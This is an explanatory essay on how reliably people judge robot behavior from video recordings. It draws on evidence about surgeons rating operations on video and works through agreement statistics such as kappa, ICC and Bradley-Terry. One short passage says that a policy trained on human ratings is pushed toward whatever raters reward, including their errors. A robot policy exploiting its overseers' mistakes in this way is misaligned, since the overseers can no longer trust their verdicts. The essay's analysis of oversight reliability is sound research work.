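# How reliably people can judge an agent's physical behavior from recordings

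## What is being judged, and how reliability is measured

Robotics researchers increasingly ask people to watch recordings of robots and say which one behaved better. They use the answers to rank and train robots, so it matters how often the answers are wrong. Researchers have studied much the same skill in surgery and judged sports for decades, and both fields have evidence that robotics does not yet have.

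In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) showed three annotators pairs of videos of a robot attempting one of seven tabletop tasks and asked which attempt was better. One task was to pick up a cup and set it upright on a plate. In one video the robot might do this in a single movement, while in the other it might miss the cup and try again before succeeding. The videos came from a simulator that the team had matched to a real robot. The annotators did not know which policy (the program that chooses a robot's actions from what it senses) controlled the robot in each video. They were told to weigh smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force, and they could not call a tie. The team treated the majority vote as the right answer, and the only independent information they had to check it against was a record of whether each attempt had succeeded.

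Some teams use such verdicts to rank policies. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities ran two unnamed policies one after the other on a real robot and stated which they preferred. Other teams use the verdicts for training. They fit a reward model, a program that predicts which behavior people prefer, and then train a policy to score well on it. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people chose between robot videos played side by side, giving 500 comparisons for each of two tasks. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes both uses as starting from the same question, "which of these two?"

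In either case, the person who answers is an overseer, someone who decides whether an agent's behavior passes, needs correction or earns a reward. Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. Judging a robot from a video is a small example of that problem, because the video shows only part of the behavior the overseer has to judge.

### The two parallels and where they break

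Surgeons rate other surgeons' operations, live or on video, with checklists and scales. Judges in gymnastics, diving and figure skating score a minute or so of movement. In both fields, raters watch skilled physical action and give ratings that have consequences. Both also have records that let researchers compare raters, though neither task is the same as judging a robot.

| | Surgery | Judged sports | Robot recordings |
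|---|---|---|---|
| What the rater watches | Video or a live operation | A live performance, in some sports with video review | Mostly video, in some studies a live robot |
| Form of the verdict | Checklist or score | Score | Usually a choice between two attempts |
| Performer | Human | Human | Machine |
| Did the performer train to please the rater? | In part: trainees may know the checklist | Yes, under published rules | Yes, if ratings trained the policy; otherwise no |

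The last row probably matters most. Training on ratings pushes a policy toward whatever raters reward, including their mistakes, while a surgeon has far less reason to adapt to raters in this way. Atreya and colleagues list a version of this risk among the limits of their own ranking, since a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. They thought the robots of 2025 were too limited for this to be likely yet. The row about bodies also matters, because raters have moved a human body all their lives, and that experience may not help them judge the movements of a robot's hand. Any conclusion about robots drawn from how people judge surgeons or gymnasts is therefore an inference.

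### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is how consistently raters give the same verdict on the same performance. Accuracy is how closely their verdicts match the true quality of the performance, which someone has to establish by other means.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between the two. Three raters compare four pairs of videos of the cup task. In one video of each pair, the agent grips the cup almost hard enough to crack it. That attempt also looks steadier, because a tightly held cup does not wobble. A force sensor in the hand measures the grip force, but the raters see only the video.

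| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Better attempt, from the force sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | B |
| 2 | B | B | B | A |
| 3 | A | A | A | B |
| 4 | B | B | B | A |

Annotators can agree 100% of the time and still have zero accuracy. That case is extreme, but in practice annotators do judge robots from incomplete recordings. A robot's trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and a video records only part of it. Wang and colleagues asked their annotators to judge force from video alone, so the annotators had to infer it from visible signs such as a wobble or a slip.

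How often two raters agree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy, but high agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy. When they disagree about a pair in which one attempt really is better, exactly one of them is wrong. Two raters who agree on 80% of pairs can therefore have an average accuracy anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on how often they are right when they agree.

Researchers in medicine and education often speak of reliability and validity instead. Validity here is close to accuracy, and reliability is a little narrower than agreement. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) use "reliability" only for how well ratings tell one patient from another, and complain that studies confuse it with agreement.

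What separates agreement from accuracy is the kind of error raters make. Think of a score as a sum:

score = true quality + error all raters share + error of this rater alone

The last term is random error, which differs from rater to rater because one glances away, for example, or another feels generous. Averaging across raters shrinks it. The shared term is systematic error, or bias, which averaging does not reduce. Suppose a bad camera angle lowers every rater's score by 1 point, and individual errors are typically about 2 points. With 16 raters, the individual part of the error in the average falls to about 2/√16, or half a point, but the 1-point error from the camera angle remains, however many raters are added.

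### Kappa: agreement beyond chance

Two people who guess will still agree some of the time. Kappa subtracts that part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Obstetrician A calls 6 abnormal, obstetrician C calls 9, and they agree on 17 of the 20, or 0.85. If each assigned labels at random but at their usual rates, both would say "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 of cases and "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

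For a choice between two videos in random order, chance agreement is simply one half, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70.

When an event is rare, raw percent agreement can make raters look much more reliable than they are. Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 robot attempts as unsafe, but only one attempt is on both lists. They agree on that attempt and on the 81 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 82%. Agreement expected by chance is also 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is zero.

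With more than two raters, "agreement" can mean either that everyone agrees or the average agreement over all pairs of raters. If three people judge by tossing coins, all three will agree a quarter of the time, while any two will agree half the time, so the two measures can't be compared directly. An average can also hide one unusual rater. In the obstetric example, the five doctors together reach 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.45. Doctor E calls 12 of the 20 recordings abnormal, far more than most of the others. Without E, agreement is 88% and kappa is 0.75.

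### The intraclass correlation: how much of a score is real

For scores on a scale, most studies report the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between performances:

ICC = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) illustrates the ICC with made-up X-ray measurements of how far six people can bend one joint of the lower spine. The true angles are 28, 20, 20, 22, 22 and 20 degrees, and the measured angles are 28, 20, 24, 18, 26 and 16 degrees. The true angles have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so the ICC, the share of the variance in the measurements that comes from true differences between people, is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8) = 0.43.

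In real studies, the true values are unknown, so researchers estimate the true variance from how much different raters' scores rise and fall together. A mistake that all raters make about the same performances therefore counts as true variance, and an ICC cannot detect it.

The ICC also depends on how much the performers differ from one another. If the measurement error stayed the same but the true angles of the six people measured had only a quarter of the variance, the ICC would drop from 0.43 to 0.16. A low ICC among robots of nearly equal skill therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the raters were careless.

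The usual verbal labels for ICC values don't settle much either, because sources define them differently. Koo and Li call values below 0.5 poor, up to 0.75 moderate, up to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. *Are Your Assessment Scores and Feedback Reliable?* (Jogerst, Park and Petrusa, 2021), a guide for surgical educators, calls anything from 0.40 to 0.75 good, including an ICC of 0.45, which is poor on Koo and Li's scale.

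### Why a correlation is not agreement

If one rater gives five performances 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 points, and a second rater gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the ordinary correlation between their scores is 1, even though they never give the same score. With a pass mark of 6, the first rater passes four performers and the second passes two. Bland and Altman write in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, "The use of correlation is misleading."

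The consistency version of the ICC ignores this gap and gives 1 here, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as error by including the variance between raters in the denominator, as formulated in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark. The performances have a variance of 2.5, the two raters' averages (7 and 5) have a variance of 2, and there is no other error, so the absolute-agreement ICC is 2.5 / (2.5 + 2) = 0.56.

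Which version to use depends on what the scores are for. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that, in ratings of faces, a consistent difference between raters does little harm to a ranking but undermines any fixed cutoff. This is one advantage of having raters compare two attempts, since a strict rater will be strict with both.

Studies of surgical skill often mistakenly use correlation to measure agreement between raters. Groenier, Brummer and colleagues reviewed 247 publications in *Reliability of Observational Assessment Methods for Outcome-based Assessment of Surgical Skill*. They found that half of the reliability figures for rating scales, and 40% of those for checklists, were correlations or Cronbach's alpha, a measure built from correlations. Those figures may well be higher than the raters' actual agreement.

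### What averaging can and cannot do

If one rater has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

In an example from a guide by Jogerst and colleagues, two raters mark a trainee's gallbladder removal on an eight-item checklist and agree on six items, or 75%. The guide reports an ICC of 0.53, which is the reliability of the two raters' average score. For a single rater, the same marks give an ICC of 0.36, which the Spearman-Brown formula converts to the two-rater figure (2 × 0.36 / 1.36 = 0.53). Kappa is 0.33. Because the same marks can produce such different figures, a reader has to know which one a study is quoting.

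The gap between the reliability of one rater and that of the panel's average widens with more raters. *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance* reports an ICC of 0.325 for one rater's verdict on a dog's overall performance and 0.879 for the average, which is about what the formula predicts for 15 raters. The scores of at least one pair of those raters had a slight negative correlation. The panel's average may still be useful, but its higher ICC doesn't show that any one rater is reliable.

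The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. Suppose the variance of one rater's scores consists of 4 parts true quality, 2 parts error shared by all raters (such as from a camera angle that makes some attempts look better than others) and 4 parts individual error. The raters' scores then correlate at 0.6, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.94 for the average of ten raters. But averaging reduces only the individual error, from 4 parts to 0.4, so true quality accounts for 4 of the remaining 6.4 parts, or 0.63 of the variance. Even with infinitely many raters, this share would be only 0.67.

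Majority votes work the same way. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same errors because the same views mislead them, the majority is right only 70% of the time, even though the votes are unanimous.

### From comparisons to a scale

In a pairwise comparison, an evaluator judges which of two performances is better without having to score either. This can reveal differences that scores miss. Evaluators in the RoboArena project regularly gave two policies the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved more swiftly or confidently.

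To turn many comparisons into a ranking, researchers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each policy a strength, here a and b, and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If A and B have equal strengths, raters should prefer A in 50% of comparisons. If a is 1.5 and b is 0.5, the difference is 1 and raters should prefer A in 73% of comparisons. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to every strength leaves the predictions unchanged. To fit the model, a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. The model also makes testable predictions. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they should prefer A to C 88% of the time. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same equation trains a reward model, with predicted reward in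 place of strength.

A fitted strength measures what raters prefer. If they share a taste for steady-looking motion over a gentle grip, more comparisons will only measure that taste more precisely. The model also places every policy on a single scale, but one attempt may be faster and the other safer. Two raters who disagree about such a pair may both have seen it correctly but value different qualities. Torne and colleagues argue that an "overall" preference is ambiguous in these cases, and they have annotators compare speed, safety and other qualities separately.

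*RobotArena ∞* (2025) lets evaluators declare a tie, while Wang and colleagues force a choice. When two attempts are nearly equal, a forced choice is close to random, so even careful raters agree less often. An agreement figure therefore depends as much on the mix of easy and hard pairs as on the raters' skill.

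## How far surgeons agree when they rate operations on video

In most studies of agreement between surgeons, a researcher removes names and training levels from a video of an operation, then two or more experienced surgeons watch it separately and fill in a rating form. In keyhole surgery the camera is already inside the patient, so the video shows instruments and tissue but not the person operating. Moorthy, Munz and colleagues favored video in *Objective assessment of technical skills in surgery* (2003), partly because raters need not know whose work they are watching.

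### What the forms ask

The best-known form is OSATS, the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills. It began as an exam with six stations, where trainees performed short procedures on live animals or models. Its global scale has seven items, each scored from 1 to 5, with written descriptions for scores of 1, 3 and 5. Three of the items, paraphrased from Moorthy and colleagues, give the flavor:

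| Item | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for tissue | Often uses needless force or causes damage | Careful, with occasional accidental damage | Handles tissue well throughout |
| Time and motion | Many wasted moves | Efficient, with some wasted moves | As economical as possible |
| Instrument handling | Repeatedly hesitant or awkward | Competent, occasionally stiff | Fluid |

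The other four cover knowledge of the instruments, use of assistants, planning ahead and knowledge of the procedure.

In robot-assisted surgery, a surgeon steers the instruments from a console. Raters often use GEARS, the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills, which scores the surgeon, not the robot. *Preliminary translational assessment of robotic surgery skills for vascular dissection* lists its six items as depth perception, two-handed dexterity, efficiency, force control, autonomy and control of the robot. To score force control, raters have to infer force from what they can see, as Wang and colleagues' annotators did with robot videos.

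Unlike these global scales, a checklist records whether the surgeon took particular steps, which leaves the rater less to interpret. That should help agreement, but it can miss the quality of the work, since a clumsy surgeon can still complete every step. In *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents* (1997), twenty residents took the exam twice, once on live animals and once on models, and examiners graded them with checklists, global scales and pass/fail verdicts. Reliability between examiners averaged 0.64 to 0.72 across stations. The global scores distinguished between residents at different levels of training, while the checklist scores did not. A robot's success record can also miss the quality of the work, which is one reason robotics teams ask people for preferences as well.

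Some items are hard to rate from video. In *Implementation and validation of a competency assessment tool for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a study of gallbladder removals, raters agreed poorly on the OSATS items about knowledge of the procedure and use of instruments. The recordings had no sound, so the raters could not hear what the trainees asked for. Dean, Buchan and colleagues (2019), in *Ophthalmic simulated surgical competency assessment rubric (Sim-OSSCAR) for trabeculectomy*, found a similar problem in a form for simulated glaucoma surgery. Agreement fell below their threshold on only one of 20 items, the one about keeping the work centered under the microscope. The recording camera gave raters a closer view than the surgeon had.

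### The pooled figures

Groenier and colleagues reviewed 247 publications from up to the end of 2016. They set two conditions for using a rating form in high-stakes decisions, such as whether a surgeon keeps a license. The form's reliability should be at least 0.90, and the statistic used to calculate it should measure agreement, not just correlation. Only 14% of the 491 reliability estimates in the publications met both conditions.

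Correlations and Cronbach's alpha, which make up half of the figures for rating scales, fail the second condition outright. Counting every ICC as a correlation-type statistic raises the share to 92%. Raters' scores can correlate strongly and still differ. In *Deep learning prediction of error and skill in robotic prostatectomy suturing*, two raters' OSATS scores for ten videos correlated at 0.954 but differed by 2.1 points on average.

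Groenier and colleagues could pool results from only 14 of the 247 publications, because the rest didn't give enough information to obtain both an agreement figure and its margin of error. The pooled kappa was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.89), and the pooled raw agreement was 0.84 (0.71 to 0.96).

Those figures are respectable, but both are below 0.90, and they probably don't represent the whole field. Eleven of the 14 publications covered only simulated operations, and none had more than 41 performers. Results also varied between studies by more than chance would explain. Groenier and colleagues left the ICC, the statistic researchers use most often for rating scales, out of the pooled figures because they knew of no way to calculate the margin of error for the version they needed.

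For pass/fail verdicts, pooled raw agreement was a perfect 1.0, but pooled kappa was only 0.61, lower than for checklists (0.82) or rating scales (0.79). The gap between raw agreement and kappa may mean little, because each figure comes from just two studies, and not the same two. But when most trainees pass, chance agreement is high, which alone can produce such a gap. A standard of 0.90 is therefore much easier to meet with raw agreement than with kappa.

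Checklists also had higher raw agreement than rating scales (0.84 versus 0.69). Groenier and colleagues do not conclude that checklists are more reliable, because the studies also differed in their procedures, raters and trainees.

### What one rater's score is worth

Hospitals often rely on a single supervisor's answer to a single question to assess a resident. In *How Reliable are Single-Question Workplace-Based Assessments in Surgery?*, Gates, Krumm and colleagues (2024) tested how reliable such answers are. Nine faculty surgeons each watched the same six operations and rated the resident in each on performance, need for supervision and independence. The intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) ranged from 0.33 to 0.47.

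The Spearman-Brown formula, turned around, gives the number of raters k whose average would reach a target reliability R when one rater has reliability r:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

If a single rater's reliability (r) is 0.47, the number of raters whose average would reach a reliability of 0.90 is 0.9 × 0.53 / (0.47 × 0.1) = 10.1, which rounds up to 11. If r is 0.33, the number is 18.3, which rounds up to 19. The average of all nine faculty members in the study would reach only 0.82 to 0.89. These numbers are rough because six videos give an imprecise ICC, and they assume that the raters' errors are independent. Gates and colleagues conclude that a reliable assessment needs many observations by many raters.

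More recent studies have found even less agreement. Xiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Video-Derived Digital Operative Metrics and GEARS Scores in Robotic Surgery*, filmed 42 surgeons operating on pigs at the end of a seven-day robotic surgery course. Seven experts, who had each performed more than 500 robotic operations, scored every video with GEARS. In three batches of videos, the ICC for the seven experts' average score was 0.60, 0.71 and 0.64, which is equivalent to 0.18 to 0.26 for a single expert. *Global evaluative assessment of robotic skills* (2012), an early test of GEARS, had reported excellent reliability.

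Zwart, van den Broek and colleagues (2025), in *Video Grading of Bile Duct Anastomoses During Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy Predicts Bile Leak*, studied 259 videos of practicing surgeons joining the bile duct to the bowel during robotic operations on the pancreas. A second grader rescored a random 65 of the videos with a six-item version of OSATS. The two trained graders ranked the same operations quite differently. Their total scores correlated at only 0.255, and their scores for gentleness with tissue at 0.066, which is indistinguishable from zero. The scores still carried some information, since low ones went with more bile leaks.

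Raters can agree much more closely when they score a small, well-defined action. In *Automation of surgical skill assessment using a three-stage machine learning algorithm*, board-certified surgeons scored 949 videos, about 15 seconds long on average, of a surgeon applying a clip during gallbladder removal. The ICC for a single rater was 0.79. *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety* found intermediate agreement. A surgeon and a resident each judged 283 gallbladder removals on three criteria for whether the operator had exposed the anatomy properly. The ICC was 0.632 for the average of their scores, or about 0.46 for a single rater.

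| What raters scored | Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on pigs, with GEARS (Xiao and colleagues) | 0.18–0.26 | 26–42 |
| Residents in six operations, with single questions (Gates and colleagues) | 0.33–0.47 | 11–19 |
| Exposure of the anatomy in gallbladder removal | 0.46 | 11 |
| Applying one surgical clip | 0.79 | 3 |

A typical robot video shows one short task, so it is more like the surgical clip than a whole operation. That is mildly encouraging, but the studies in the table also differ in ways other than video length, particularly in how much the performers' skill varied.

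### A wide range of skill makes raters look better

Dean and colleagues recorded eight eye surgeons performing a glaucoma operation on artificial eyes. Four were trainees who had assisted in fewer than five such operations, and four had performed more than 100. Four expert graders scored every video out of 40 without knowing the surgeons' experience. The trainees averaged 4.2 points and the experienced surgeons 33.4. No grader gave a trainee more than 14 or an experienced surgeon less than 28.

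Because the team published each grader's total for each video, it is possible to calculate how reliability depends on who is in the sample:

| Videos included | Range of average scores | ICC for one grader |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.5 to 37.3 | 0.99 |
| The four experienced surgeons | 29.8 to 37.3 | 0.76 |
| The three lowest-scoring novices | 0.5 to 1.5 | About 0 |

The graders' precision hardly changed. Their scores for the same video typically varied by about 1.5 points across all eight videos and 1.9 points across those of the experienced surgeons. The ICC fell because the experienced surgeons differed less from one another than the full group did. Four performers are too few for a precise estimate, but the ICC formula gives a lower value when performers differ less.

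The same scores can be used as pairwise comparisons. There are 16 ways to pair a novice with an experienced surgeon, and all four graders scored the experienced surgeon higher in every pair, so all 64 comparisons were correct. For two experienced surgeons who averaged 31.5 and 29.75 points, two graders scored the first higher, one scored the second higher and one gave them equal scores.

Researchers can raise a reliability figure by choosing more varied performers, even if they do so for good reasons. In *A video anchored rating scale leads to high inter-rater reliability*, Patnaik, Anton and Stefanidis gave raters example clips of poor, average and excellent suturing, then tested the scale on 15 videos, three from each fifth of the range of an objective suturing score. The ICC was 0.98 for the average of 11 raters, while individual raters' scores correlated at 0.80. Earlier work by the same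 group, without the example clips, had found an ICC of about 0.7. The clips may well have helped, but no study had compared the two versions directly, and a sample spread so evenly from worst to best favors high agreement with or without clips.

In *Development and preliminary validation of a new task-based objective procedure-specific assessment*, Nikolian, Camacho and colleagues (2024) found that experts generally agreed more on easy cases than on hard ones. Six experts marked eight aspects of 20 hernia repairs as safe or unsafe. Their agreement ranged from 0.65 to 0.97 on Gwet's AC2, an alternative to kappa that tends to be higher when nearly all verdicts are the same.

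A narrow range of skill may also explain part of the low agreement in Xiao and colleagues' study. The 42 surgeons had all just finished the same course, and most had years of experience in keyhole surgery. Whatever the cause, one expert's scores would not be enough to rank these surgeons reliably.

Close comparisons often matter most with robots, because developers often want to know whether a new version of a policy is slightly better than the last one. If people rate robots as they rate surgeons, they will agree least on these close pairs. An agreement figure from a robot study is therefore most useful when the researchers report close pairs separately.

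Ratings can be just as hard to interpret when performers only have to meet a minimum standard. Blencowe, King and colleagues (2025), in *Development and application of quality assurance methods for interventions*, used a modified OSATS to check surgeons entering a trial of esophageal cancer operations. They expected qualified surgeons to score at least 3 on each item, and 90.7% of the scores met that standard. Two assessors gave one video a 1 and a 2 for tissue handling, but a third, more experienced assessor gave it a 4. After a discussion, the team took no further action. Just over half of the 62 videos had only one assessor, so this kind of disagreement could not have been detected in those videos.

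### High agreement with almost no accuracy

The agreement figures so far don't show that the raters were right. *Expanded Access to Video-Based Laparoscopic Skills Assessments* (Lund, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) reports both agreement and accuracy. Sixty-one surgeons from ten institutions, none trained as raters for this exercise, watched two videos of peg transfer, a drill in which a trainee uses keyhole instruments to move small objects between pegs. They scored both videos with OSATS and with MISTELS, which was designed for such drills and focuses on time and errors.

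| Form | Agreement among the surgeons (kappa) | Accuracy (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| OSATS | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| MISTELS | 0.85 | 0.18 |

Accuracy here presumably means how well the surgeons' scores matched those of the study's expert raters, six experienced proctors. If so, the surgeons agreed well with one another on OSATS but matched the experts hardly better than chance.

This result could occur if the surgeons were all stricter, or all more lenient, than the experts. If the experts gave the two performances a 2 and a 3 on some item, and nearly all the surgeons gave them a 3 and a 4, the surgeons would agree almost perfectly with one another but not with the experts. They would still have ranked the two performances correctly. The surgeons might instead have rated the worse performance higher, and we can't tell which happened from the two kappas alone.

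The study also used only two videos, so it can't provide a general error rate. Its 61 raters give a fairly precise picture of how surgeons score these two performances, but another two might be much easier or harder to score. If one performance was plainly better than the other, that alone could have raised agreement. The study does show that experienced surgeons can agree closely and still be far from the reference scores. Lund and colleagues conclude that untrained surgeons can successfully carry out such assessments, which the agreement figures support much better than the accuracy figures do.

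The experts' scores are also ratings, so a rater could match them and still be wrong. Patnaik and colleagues used a more independent standard, a score calculated from the time taken, the placement of the stitch and whether the knot held. Their three attending surgeons' ratings correlated with it at 0.84. This is good evidence that surgeons can recognize large differences in suturing from video, but weaker evidence about small differences, because skill varied widely in the sample. Some of the correlation may also reflect the time taken, which anyone can see on a video.

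### A trial run for certification

The American Board of Surgery certifies surgeons in the United States through written and oral exams, and relies on the directors of their training programs to assess technical skill. *An American Board of Surgery Pilot of Video Assessment*, by Pryor, Lendvay and colleagues, describes an attempt to add video. The board assigned 546 invited surgeons to three commercial platforms, and 274 took part. Each surgeon was asked to upload three videos of their own operations and to review six by other surgeons, whose identities were hidden. Reviewers rated the videos using OSATS and added comments.

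In a survey afterwards, 74% of participants thought the feedback would help their practice, and two-thirds thought video review could help identify underperforming surgeons. Practical obstacles included hospital firewalls and patients who refused to be recorded. About 86% of participants worried about how the method would work for open surgery, where no camera is already in place.

The pilot did not measure whether reviewers agreed. If every participant had done their full share of reviewing, each video would have received two reviews on average. The average of two reviews would have a reliability of 0.50 to 0.64, based on what Gates and colleagues found for single questions. Reaching 0.90 would take 11 to 19 reviews per video, or 33 to 57 from each surgeon instead of six. The full OSATS form might be more reliable than a single question, but Zwart and colleagues' results give little reason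 to expect that.

One of the three platforms, C-SATS, also offers ratings by crowds of reviewers. *Evaluating the evaluators* found that C-SATS's GEARS scores for residents and practicing surgeons had a standard deviation of less than half a point, so a cutoff score for competence would be hard to choose.

Pryor and colleagues write that the board would have to assess reviewers' training and reliability if their scores had greater consequences. For now they propose using video review for feedback, with credit for taking part. A surgeon can ignore a colleague's mistaken comment much more easily than a failed certification.

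## Whether video ratings predict what happens to patients

One way to check whether surgeons accurately rate another surgeon's skill is to compare their ratings with outcomes they did not see, such as how often that surgeon's patients bleed or need a second operation. If the raters merely shared a taste for a certain style of operating, there would be no particular reason to expect their ratings to predict complication rates.

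Most of these studies test whether the rating of one video predicts results across all of a surgeon's patients, which is a little like judging a robot's policy from one recorded attempt. A few test whether the rating of an operation predicts the outcome for that patient.

### The Michigan study

For *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues asked 20 Michigan surgeons to each submit a video of a keyhole gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. The surgeons chose their own videos and were meant to pick a representative one. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know whose work they were watching, rated each video from 1 to 5 on several aspects of technique. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The team compared them with the outcomes of 10,343 patients in an audited registry, after adjusting for differences in the patients'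 risk.

| Outcome | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Second operation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmission | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Death | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Operating time | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

These are large differences, especially since the raters saw only one operation per surgeon. Averaging at least ten ratings per video probably helped.

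The study is smaller than its number of patients suggests. More patients give a more precise complication rate for each surgeon, but each quarter still contains only five surgeons. There were also very few deaths. If each group had treated a quarter of the patients, the rates in the table would correspond to about seven deaths in one group and one in the other.

### Other outcomes and other operations

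*Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* (Scally, Varban and colleagues, 2016) followed up the Michigan result with one-year data on 3,631 patients. Higher ratings had predicted safer operations, but they did not predict better results after a year. Patients of the highly rated surgeons had lost 67.2% of their excess weight, against 68.5% for patients of the lowest-rated surgeons. High blood pressure and sleep apnea had resolved about equally often in both groups, and diabetes had resolved more often among patients of the lowest-rated surgeons (78.8% against 72.8%).

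Long-term outcomes may depend more on technique in cancer surgery. *Surgical Technical Skill and Long-Term Survival After Surgery for Colon Cancer* (Stenger, 2020) describes a study in which patients of highly rated surgeons in Illinois survived longer. Becker's ASC's *Surgeon skill increases colon cancer survival rates, study says* reports that their risk of dying over five years was 70% lower. The researchers suspected that skilled surgeons removed more of the cancerous lymph nodes.

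The Michigan result did not fully hold for a simpler weight-loss operation, sleeve gastrectomy, in which the surgeon removes most of the stomach. In *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019) collected videos from 25 surgeons and found no significant link between ratings and overall complication rates. The correlation was 0.213, so if anything, higher ratings went with more complications. Its 95% confidence interval is about −0.20 to 0.56, so a strong protective link is unlikely but a weak one is possible. Highly rated surgeons did have lower rates of some problems, including bleeding (0.85% against 1.27%) and second operations (0.24% against 0.92%).

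Surgeons' ratings on gastric bypass also did not predict their results in sleeve gastrectomy. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) compared the two for 20 surgeons and found almost the same complication rates among the highest- and lowest-rated.

A study of colon surgery in Illinois had more hopeful results. Seventeen surgeons each submitted a video of a keyhole operation to remove the right side of the colon, and at least ten peers and two experts rated each video. Patients of higher-rated surgeons had fewer complications, both after colon operations and across all the surgeons' operations.

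| Operation rated | Operations followed up | Complications, lowest-rated surgeons | Complications, highest-rated surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastric bypass | Gastric bypass | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Gastric bypass | Sleeve gastrectomy | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Colon removal | Colon removal | 20.6% | 15.5% |
| Colon removal | All operations, including colon removal | 9.4% | 6.9% |

The last two rows are probably not independent. The four lowest-rated surgeons had only 26 colon operations in the registry, and the team estimated complication rates with a model that drew on every kind of operation. For all eight outcomes examined, the correlation with ratings for colon operations was within 0.03 of the correlation for all operations. That would be surprising if the two sets of rates came from separate data. The study is decent evidence that ratings predict complications, but weaker evidence that skill in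 one operation carries over to others.

The Illinois ratings explained about 26% of the variation in complication rates between surgeons. This figure does not measure how well a rating predicts any one patient's outcome.

### Surgeons' ratings of themselves

The surgeons who submitted sleeve gastrectomy videos also rated their own, and *Evaluating the Impact of Surgeon Self-Awareness by Comparing Self vs Peer Ratings* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2020) compared those ratings with their peers'. The six surgeons who most overrated themselves gave themselves scores averaging 1.58 times those from their peers. Their peers gave them 2.98 on average, so they must have rated themselves at roughly 4.7. The six who most underrated themselves gave themselves lower scores, roughly 3.6, although their peers rated them higher, at 3.79.

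Both groups had similar complication rates after sleeve gastrectomy. After gastric bypass, which is harder, the surgeons who overrated themselves had more leaks (0.65% against 0.27%). The leaks could reflect the lower skill that the peers saw rather than overconfidence, because dividing a surgeon's own score by the peers' score gives a higher ratio when the peers' score is lower. Either way, the surgeons' own ratings would have been a poor substitute for their peers' ratings.

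### Pooling the studies

*Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes* (Woods, Liberman and colleagues, 2023) pooled seven studies covering 151 surgeons and 17,932 operations. The odds ratio for any poor outcome, comparing the highest-rated surgeons with the lowest-rated, was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.66). If 14.5% of the lowest-rated surgeons' patients had complications, as in Michigan, that ratio would mean complications for 5.9% of the highest-rated surgeons' patients.

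"Any poor outcome" covers outcomes as different as complications within 30 days and incontinence three months after prostate surgery. One of the seven studies followed a single surgeon. Birkmeyer and colleagues' study dominates the pooled figure because it is by far the largest, so that figure is less of an independent confirmation than it seems. Caresyntax, a surgical software company that employed two of the authors, paid for the review.

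For individual outcomes, the review found no significant link between ratings and deaths, leaks or readmissions. It did find one for second operations, with an odds ratio of 0.44 (0.23 to 0.83). Its most precise-looking results were for three outcomes that only two studies each had reported:

| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 0.66 | 0.65 to 0.68 |
| Bowel obstruction | 0.33 | 0.30 to 0.35 |
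| Any medical complication | 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.27 |

These intervals are far too narrow. Woods and colleagues used the Knapp-Hartung method, in which the margin of error depends on how far apart the studies' results are. If two polls of 50 people both happened to put support for a proposal at 60%, each would have a margin of error of about 14 points, but a method based only on the gap between them would give a margin of zero. Similarly, two surgical studies with nearly the same odds ratio can give a very narrow interval even when each study is imprecise.

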